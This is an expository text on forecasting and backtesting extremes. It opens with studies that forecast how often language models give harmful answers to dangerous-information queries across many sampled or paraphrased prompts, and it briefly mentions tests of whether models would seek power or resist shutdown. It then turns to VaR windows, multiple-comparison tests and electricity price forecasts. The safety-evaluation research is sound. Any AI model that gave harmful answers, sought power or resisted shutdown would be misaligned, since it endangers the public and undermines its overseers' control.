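Language-model developers have an advantage over forecasters of war, because they can generate as many test cases as they can afford. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses 9,999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of such an answer the query's elicitation probability, p. They forecast the largest p among n future queries from a much smaller sample of m queries:

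1. Estimate p for each of the m queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

A straight line here means an exponential tail for ψ, or a GPD with shape zero. It also means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose −log p is 8.6 for the top query in 100 (p = 0.02%) and 2.72 for the top query in 1,000 (p = 6.6%), a factor of 3.16. The line then gives 0.86 for the top query in 10,000 (p = 42%) and 0.27 for the top query in 100,000 (p = 76%). A developer who saw only the first two probabilities might think the model fairly safe.

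The conversion in step 2 also keeps every forecast below 100%, whereas the GPD for war deaths assigns some probability to a war killing more people than exist.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for 19 kinds of dangerous information, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, which lack the later training that teaches a model to refuse. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. The rival method fitted a normal distribution to all m scores, which makes −log p log-normal. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

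| Quantity | Tail line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Largest p: average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Largest p: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries with p above a set level: average error | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output: average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal curve is fitted to every query, but most queries provide little information about the worst ones. Similarly, Aidan Goth (2023) notes in *Forecasting extreme outcomes* that a normal distribution describes most people's heights well but underestimates how common very tall and very short people are.

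More data improved only the tail line's forecasts. As the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the tail line's average error for the largest p fell from 2.0 to 1.3, while the log-normal's stayed at about 2.3 to 2.4. For the third row of the table, Jones and colleagues also averaged the forecasts from many random samples. This halved the tail line's error, to 0.38, but reduced the log-normal's only to 3.45. So about half of the tail line's error came from which queries happened to be in the sample, while nearly all of the log-normal's came from its wrong shape.

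The tail line's forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, yet 72% were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have missed by an average of at least 3.4 powers of ten, or a factor of 2,500. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. But 100,000 queries allow only one such test per topic and model, so the 86% comes from few cases.

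The upward bias is also larger than Jones and colleagues' benchmark implies. Their forecast is the level that one query in n exceeds, and the largest of n queries exceeds the true level about 63% of the time, as with a 100-year level over a century. A perfect tail line would therefore be too low in about 63% of cases, not the half they expect of an unbiased method. Theirs was too low in 34%. For a safety test, overestimating is the better error.

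In a more realistic experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The tail line's average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in the sample would remain the worst. In multiple-choice tests of whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, when they averaged over ten questions at a time, the tail line had the smaller error in powers of ten, but the log-normal had the smaller error in percentage points.

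Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues tested factors of at most about a thousand, though they suggest that forecasts for deployed models, which answer billions of queries, need only slightly more extrapolation. They chose the exponential tail partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, and they did not test it against the other two extreme-value types. If the true shape of ψ were −0.1 instead of zero, the straight line would overstate the rise in the score by 25% for a hundredfold extrapolation and by 85% for a millionfold one. A test at the shorter range could easily miss this error. In one application, they found that forecasts were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

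### A random split of 7,725 queries

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, improve the first step, estimating p. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original and 1 in 10 in the copy. A thousand samples from the original would usually contain no harmful answers, while a thousand from the copy would contain about 100. Those 100 have an average weight of 0.001, so the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model.

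Small samples can also rank models wrongly. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each of 313 test queries once, using their most likely words, each model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries. After 10,000 random answers per query, the shares were 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen.

To forecast risk on unseen queries, Angell and colleagues took 309 queries, each in 25 paraphrases, or 7,725 in all. They estimated p for every one, put a random 30% in an evaluation set, and used these to forecast the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with p no higher than τ, the forecast chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

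1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They report that this closely matched the held-out queries at several levels of τ. The result supports the estimates of p within the range of the evaluation set, but the test was easier than it sounds in two ways.

First, the test involved little extrapolation. The held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and the formula uses the observed shares with no extreme-value model. Above the highest evaluation value, the cumulative probability F is 1, so the formula forecasts zero chance of anything worse. But in a random 30/70 split, the riskiest query lands in the held-out set 70% of the time.

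The paraphrases also made the two sets alike, because a random split almost always puts some versions of each original query in both. The versions were far from duplicates, since rewording could change p by several powers of ten, but the test set contained practically no new subjects. Holding out all 25 versions of some queries would have tested whether the forecast holds for new queries.

### Extrapolating in scale and in time

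A random split assigns queries to two sets by chance, so both sets come from the same distribution and differ only in size and random variation. This is a good way to test whether the tail of a small sample predicts the worst case in a large one. But it can't test whether earlier data predict later data, because shuffling puts early and late queries in both sets.

Suppose a developer logs queries for a year, and the share that are dangerous rises steadily from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 as users learn new tricks. If the developer splits the queries at random into one set for fitting the model and another for testing it, both sets have an average share of about 0.055%, and the forecast looks accurate. In real use, though, the model has to predict later queries from earlier ones. If the developer fits it to the first 30% of the year, when the average share is 0.024%, and tests it on the remaining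 70%, when the average is 0.069%, the forecast is too low by a factor of nearly three.

Neither language-model study ran this kind of test. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that users may adapt to a model. They suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would produce the dated records needed to backtest them month by month. The developer would also need to record the date of each model update, since a new version can change p for every query at once.

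A test ordered by date mixes extrapolation in scale with extrapolation in time if the later period also has more queries. To separate them, the developer could also split the same log at random into samples of the same two sizes. The error on the random split shows the effect of scale, and any extra error in the dated test, beyond what chance would produce, shows the effect of time. However, one year of records might contain only one or two major changes in how people use a model, so even millions of queries would give a poor idea of how large the next change could be.

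## Choosing the window and comparing many models

A backtest in date order still leaves the analyst several choices, such as how much past data to use for each forecast, where to set the threshold and how many models to try. Each choice can change which model ranks first.

### How many extremes a window contains

Short windows adapt quickly to change but contain few extreme values. Suppose an analyst fits a GPD to the daily losses above their 95% quantile, so that one day in 20 is an exceedance. In large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape is (1 + ξ)/√k, where ξ is the true shape and k is the number of exceedances. The table below assumes that ξ is 0.2. Its fourth column gives the standard error of the estimated distance from the threshold to the 0.1% VaR, as a percentage of that distance. The last column gives the actual chance that a loss exceeds the fitted 1% VaR, ignoring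 estimation error, if volatility has been 50% higher over the past 100 days than it was before.

| Window | Expected exceedances | Standard error of shape | Error in distance to 0.1% VaR | Real chance of exceeding 1% VaR after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 days | 12.5 | 0.34 | 57% | 2.1% |
| 500 days | 25 | 0.24 | 41% | 3.3% |
| 1,500 days | 75 | 0.14 | 23% | 5.3% |

With 250 days, the range within one standard error of the true shape runs from −0.14, which implies a finite maximum, to 0.54, which implies infinite variance. With 1,500 days the shape estimate is far more accurate, but 93% of the window dates from before the rise. With a tail exponent of 5, the rise makes any given large loss 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely, and the long window barely reflects this change.

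The McNeil–Frey method eases the conflict because its volatility model adapts within days, so the GPD can use a long window of residuals. Annual maxima don't allow this, because a 30-year window contains only 30 of them. Economists face the same choice of window length in ordinary forecasting. In *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) ask whether to forecast inflation from the last 30 years of data or the last 10, and note that accuracy is often quite sensitive to the choice.

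The window also determines how many forecasts are left to score. From 2,000 days of data, a 250-day window leaves 1,750 forecasts and a 1,500-day window leaves 500. If the analyst scores each window on all its available dates, the short window's dates may include a crash that the long window's dates do not. Scoring both on the last 500 days makes the comparison fair, but those days should contain only about five exceedances of a 1% VaR.

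### Searching for a favourable window

Many studies report results for just one window, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried others first. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists earlier studies of monthly exchange rates that used windows from 93 to 216 months.

Rossi and Inoue measured the effect of such a search by simulating series of 200 observations in which the null hypothesis was true. A researcher who tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and reported the most significant result would reject the null in 17.5–25.3% of samples, depending on the test, instead of the intended 5%. Trying only five windows still gave a rejection rate above 13%, and longer series do not remove the problem.

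Their remedy is to compute the test for every window from 15% to 85% of the sample and compare the largest result with a stricter critical value. For a two-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level, this value is 2.75 instead of 1.96. A statistic of 2.4 at the best window would therefore no longer be significant.

Testing only one window can also miss real forecasting skill. With a 120-month window, a model based on inflation and economic output significantly outperformed a forecast of no change for the Canadian dollar and the British pound, but not for most other currencies. Rossi and Inoue's test over all windows found more evidence of skill, mainly at shorter windows. They suggest that the relationship between these variables and exchange rates changes over time, which would favour recent data.

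The figure of 2.75 is unreliable for a 1% VaR because it depends on the same large-sample approximation that fails when there are few exceedances. Reporting results for all the windows is still useful.

### Comparing whole forecasting methods

Whether two models forecast equally well can depend on the length of the window. Rossi and Inoue give an example in which a variable has mean μ and standard deviation σ. One forecaster always predicts zero, and the other predicts the average of the last R observations. Predicting zero adds μ² to the expected squared error and predicting the average adds σ²/R, so the two tie only when R = σ²/μ². If μ is a tenth of σ, they tie at 100 observations. With fewer, predicting zero is more accurate, even though the true mean is not zero.

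The same happens with extremes. For annual maxima with a true shape of 0.1 or −0.1, large-sample formulas put the break-even point between a Gumbel and a GEV at about 48 years. With a shorter window, the Gumbel has the better expected log score even though it is the wrong model. (This ignores outcomes beyond the GEV's bound, which would only help the Gumbel.)

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, therefore compare forecasting methods instead of models. A method includes the model, the way of estimating it and the window. Earlier theory tested whether two models would have equal expected loss if their parameters were at the values that the estimates approach in an infinitely long sample:

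E[L(y, f(θ₁)) − L(y, g(θ₂))] = 0

Here L is the loss, f and g are the two forecasts, and θ₁ and θ₂ are those limiting parameters. Giacomini and White use the estimates that the forecaster actually has at time t, and condition on everything known then:

E[L(yₜ₊₁, f(θ̂₁ₜ)) − L(yₜ₊₁, g(θ̂₂ₜ)) | information at t] = 0

The first test tends to favour the correctly specified model. The second can favour a simpler, wrong model if the correct one has many parameters and the window is short. The second is more relevant to someone who has to issue a forecast tomorrow. It also lets an analyst treat a GPD fitted to 250 days and one fitted to 1,500 days as competing methods.

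Conditioning on current information can also show when each model forecasts better. Suppose a short-window VaR does better after turbulent months and a long-window VaR does better after calm ones. Their average losses could be equal, but a bank would gain by switching between them. To test for this, the analyst checks whether anything known today, such as last month's volatility, helps predict tomorrow's loss differential.

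Giacomini and White applied their tests to forecasts of eight US economic series made from 146 candidate predictors. A procedure that selected predictors step by step did poorly for most series and horizons, often worse than simple benchmarks. For measures of real activity, a Bayesian method that shrinks uncertain coefficients towards simple values did best.

The theory requires estimates with limited memory, so it covers rolling windows but not expanding ones such as Krakauer's. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* also argues that the second equation cannot hold with a rolling window, which would make the null hypothesis false from the start. That objection applies to equality at every date. Equality on average is a weaker condition, and the zero-forecast example shows that it can hold, though only at one window length. In simulations, McCracken (2019), in *Tests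 of Conditional Predictive Ability*, found that the tests can be accurate and powerful in large enough samples, but tests of tail forecasts rarely have samples that large.

### Why 5,400 forecasts are not 5,400 tests

With a 1,500-day rolling window, two consecutive fits share 1,499 days. A single crash affects 1,500 forecasts in a row, so if it distorts the fitted tail, the errors last about six years.

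The outcomes can overlap too. If each day a bank forecasts its loss over the next 10 days, each outcome shares nine days with the next, and 2,500 trading days contain only 250 outcomes that don't overlap. In Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis's rainfall test, a 150-year record gives 91 test periods, but at most four of them can be chosen without overlapping one another.

Nearby sites add less information than their number suggests. If the loss differentials at N sites have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

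N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent sites. With ρ = 0.2, 100 sites are worth 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000 sites are worth 4.98. The relevant correlation is between the loss differentials, which may be lower than the correlation between the temperatures or rainfall amounts themselves.

A simple precaution is to average the differentials over all sites for each date and test the resulting series. This would turn Krakauer's 5,400 differentials into 54 yearly averages. The standard error then reflects the correlation between sites without a model of it. If the yearly averages are correlated over time, the standard error must allow for that too.

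### Many models and one test period

Four thresholds, three windows, three volatility models and two ways of estimating the GPD make 72 methods. If an analyst tries all of them on one test period and keeps the best, its score overstates how well it will forecast new data, just as in-sample fit does, because the same data were used to choose the method and to score it.

If 20 methods are exactly as good as a benchmark and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly better in a one-sided 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On average, the best of the 20 leads the benchmark by 1.9 standard errors. Methods that share most of their data and assumptions give correlated results, which makes the problem smaller but harder to calculate.

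White's "reality check", published in 2000, deals with this by testing the best result as the winner of a search. The null hypothesis is that none of the candidates has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. The test has four steps:

1. For each candidate j, compute the average differential d̄ⱼ over n dates, taking the benchmark's loss minus the candidate's.
2. Take the largest value of √n × d̄ⱼ.
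3. Draw many artificial samples from the test period in blocks of consecutive dates, keeping all candidates' differentials for a date together. In each sample, subtract the original d̄ⱼ from each candidate's new average and find the largest result, again multiplied by √n.
4. The p-value is the share of artificial samples in which this maximum is at least as large as the actual one.

Keeping the dates together preserves the correlation between candidates, so 20 nearly identical methods count as little more than one.

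Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability makes two changes to White's test. First, it divides each candidate's average lead over the benchmark by its standard error. Suppose candidate A leads by 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005, and candidate B leads by 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. White's statistic comes from B, whose lead could easily be noise, and can miss A, which leads by four standard errors. Second, Hansen's test largely removes the influence of candidates far behind the benchmark, which with 1,000 forecasts means about two standard errors or more. White's test treats these candidates as though they were as good as the benchmark, so adding bad models makes it harder for a good one to pass.

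Both tests need a benchmark, but the model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, does not. It starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally good. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest. In large samples, the models that remain include the best one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A large remaining set means the data don't show which of those models is best. In Sasaki and Omori's study of IBM shares, ten of thirteen models remained at the 0.5% level.

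None of these procedures can correct for models that the analyst tried but left out of the calculation. They also have the same problems as the Diebold–Mariano test in the far tail. Frederiksen and colleagues note that White's and Hansen's tests assume finite variance, and they derive the limiting distribution needed for a version based on subsampling. The procedures are also still biased towards less cautious forecasts when exceedances are scarce, and searching through more candidates makes such a forecast more likely to win.

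### The case against holding data back

Some econometricians doubt that out-of-sample tests deserve their reputation. In *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, Inoue and Kilian (2002) compare in-sample and out-of-sample tests of whether one variable helps to predict another. With the right critical values, both are equally unlikely to find an effect that does not exist, but the out-of-sample test more often misses a real one because splitting the data loses information. In their calculations for a single predictor, the in-sample tests had more power at every split they tried, from 30% to 70% of the sample.

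They also reject the idea that holding data back prevents data mining. After the backtest, the researcher knows how every model performed and can try another before publishing. Several researchers can unintentionally produce the same bias if each tries a different predictor and journals publish only the significant results.

Testing out of sample can greatly reduce power for extremes. For example, suppose 84 annual maxima come from a GEV with a true shape of −0.2. By large-sample formulas, the shape estimated from all 84 years is on average about 2.7 standard errors from zero, so an in-sample test would usually reject the Gumbel. In an expanding-window backtest that starts with 30 years, the GEV's expected lead over the Gumbel in total log score across the 54 forecasts is only about 0.8 standard errors, even without any infinite scores, so the backtest would usually be inconclusive.

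Diebold makes a related complaint in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*: researchers use the Diebold–Mariano test to choose between models, although simpler and more compelling full-sample methods exist. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, quote him asking why anyone would want such comparisons, "as they waste data by splitting samples". He does allow that data mining may be less likely to produce misleading results in out-of-sample tests than in in-sample ones.

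Hansen and Timmermann show how much harder it can be to find a model that falsely appears to work out-of-sample than in-sample. They simulated data in which no predictor had any effect and looked for regressions that beat a model without predictors by a fixed margin. In-sample, a single regression with four predictors had a 5% chance of doing so. Out-of-sample, a researcher had to try 4,845 such regressions, every set of four from a pool of 20, to have the same chance. False successes were rarer out-of-sample because larger models are at a disadvantage on new data.

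This reply is weaker for many comparisons of tail forecasts, because two GPDs with different thresholds or windows have the same number of parameters, so neither has the handicap that protects against a spurious winner. Hansen and Timmermann also warn that choosing the split date after seeing the results can more than quadruple the false rejection rate of a 5% test.

A better defence is that the two kinds of test often answer different questions. Inoue and Kilian test whether an effect exists, and they say that choosing the better forecasting model is a different problem. Vogel and Kroll showed that a real trend in rainfall can be too weak to improve a forecast. As a compromise, Clark and McCracken (2009) propose a full-sample test in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* of whether an effect is both real and estimated precisely enough to improve forecasts. This test could help with short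 records, but they designed it for ordinary prediction, not for return levels.

Full-sample methods also cannot make some of the comparisons that matter for extremes. AIC cannot distinguish a plug-in forecast from a Bayesian one, and it cannot be applied to historical simulation, which has no parametric likelihood. An in-sample test can favor the GEV over the Gumbel without revealing that the GEV will rule out next year's heat record, a failure that Krakauer's backtest did reveal.

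Changing conditions are another reason to hold data back for testing. Hansen and Timmermann point out that a backtest can show when a method worked and when it failed. This is useful for daily losses, where a 20-year test can include several crises. It is less useful for annual maxima, where the record may contain only one period of rapid warming. Inoue and Kilian also note that an out-of-sample test can miss a temporary effect that falls outside the test period.

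For extremes, the full sample is usually better for testing whether the shape parameter is non-zero or a trend exists, and a backtest is better for comparing forecasting procedures. If the record is too short for the backtest to distinguish between the procedures, the analyst has to rely more on physical knowledge, data from other sites and the full-sample fit.

### British electricity prices in 2025

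*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) compares models within a careful common framework that still leaves room for argument. It forecasts hourly prices in Britain's day-ahead auction, using data up to June 2024 for initial fitting, the second half of 2024 for choosing settings, and all 8,759 hours of 2025 for testing. Every model had to issue its forecast by 09:20 on the day before delivery and could train only on prices up to two days before delivery.

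The models were refitted every week on rolling windows. A linear quantile regression and a quantile regression forest, which takes its quantiles from past prices in similar conditions, used 364 days of data. A neural network used 728 days because, in the development period, it had done better with more data. LEAR, a standard benchmark based mainly on past prices, used several windows. The last model in the table is a weighted combination of the forest, the network and LEAR. Prices are in pounds per megawatt-hour, and coverage is the share of outcomes inside the 90% interval.

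| Model | CRPS | Coverage, all hours | Quantile loss, 95% | Coverage, hours above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | 6.89 | 82.3% | 2.06 | 8% |
| LEAR | 6.52 | 89.3% | 1.70 | 6% |
| Forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 1.22 | 71% |
| Neural network | 5.59 | 89.5% | 1.39 | 12% |
| Combination | 5.14 | 90.0% | 1.15 | 65% |

The network had a slightly better CRPS than the forest, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). Agrawal and O'Sullivan tested daily total scores, to avoid treating 24 related hours as independent, and allowed for correlation over the following 10 days.

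Above £200, the forest's interval contained 37 of the 52 prices and the network's only six. Agrawal and O'Sullivan conclude that average scores don't measure reliability in the tail. Fixing the £200 threshold in advance kept them from choosing a convenient one afterwards, but it doesn't avoid the forecaster's dilemma, because the last column still scores only hours that turned out to be extreme. The upper end of a 90% interval is the 95% quantile, which prices should exceed in about 438 of the 8,759 hours. A perfectly calibrated forecast could therefore miss all 52 of the highest prices if nobody could predict when they would occur.

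The forest also beats the network on the 95% quantile loss, a proper score, by 12%. This is better evidence, though Agrawal and O'Sullivan report no significance test for it. Many of the high prices came in January, so the 52 hours represent far fewer separate episodes.

The network and the forest had different windows, so the framework compares methods in Giacomini and White's sense, where a method includes the window as well as the model. It cannot show how much of the difference in performance comes from the type of model. The forest also can never forecast a price above the highest in its window. The highest price in 2023 and 2024 was £430, while the highest in 2025 was £620.

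The study reports nine pairwise tests without correcting for their number. A simple correction divides the 5% level by nine, which lowers the threshold for significance to p = 0.0056. The combination's lead over the forest easily meets this threshold (p < 0.0001), but its lead over the network does not (p = 0.011). Because the correction is conservative when tests overlap, missing the threshold weakens the result against the network but does not overturn it.

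None of the forecasts goes beyond the 95% quantile, and the CRPS is approximated from 11 quantiles between 5% and 95%. The results therefore don't show which model would best forecast a price that occurs in one hour out of 1,000. Finding out would require a model of the tail, such as a GPD fitted to the forecast errors, and many more years of data.

### Running a comparison

An analyst who has to choose between tail forecasts can work in this order:

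1. Write down the decision that depends on the forecast, the level that matters for it and a proper score for that level. A bank might use the joint score for VaR and expected shortfall at 2.5%.
2. List the candidate methods in full, with their windows, thresholds and estimation procedures. Include a simple benchmark, and keep a record of every variant tried, including the failures.
3. Count the extremes that each fitting window and the test period should contain. If fewer than about 25 outcomes should fall beyond the less cautious forecast, expect the usual significance tests to mislead. Pool sites, lengthen the test or choose a less extreme level.
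4. Divide the data by date. Use the earlier part to choose settings and leave the last part alone until those choices are final.
5. Run every method on the same forecast dates with the same information cut-off, and repeat all data-dependent steps inside each window.
6. Score every forecast, whether or not an extreme followed. Check calibration separately by counting exceedances and looking for clusters.
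7. Average the loss differentials over sites or hours that share the same weather or market conditions, so that each date counts once.
8. For two methods, use a Diebold–Mariano test with bootstrap critical values, or subsampling if the variance may be infinite and the blocks contain enough exceedances. For more, use Hansen's test or a model confidence set on the full list from step 2.
9. Repeat the comparison with other windows and without the most influential event, and report all the results next to the in-sample fit. If the ranking changes, treat the methods as unresolved and choose according to which error would cost more.
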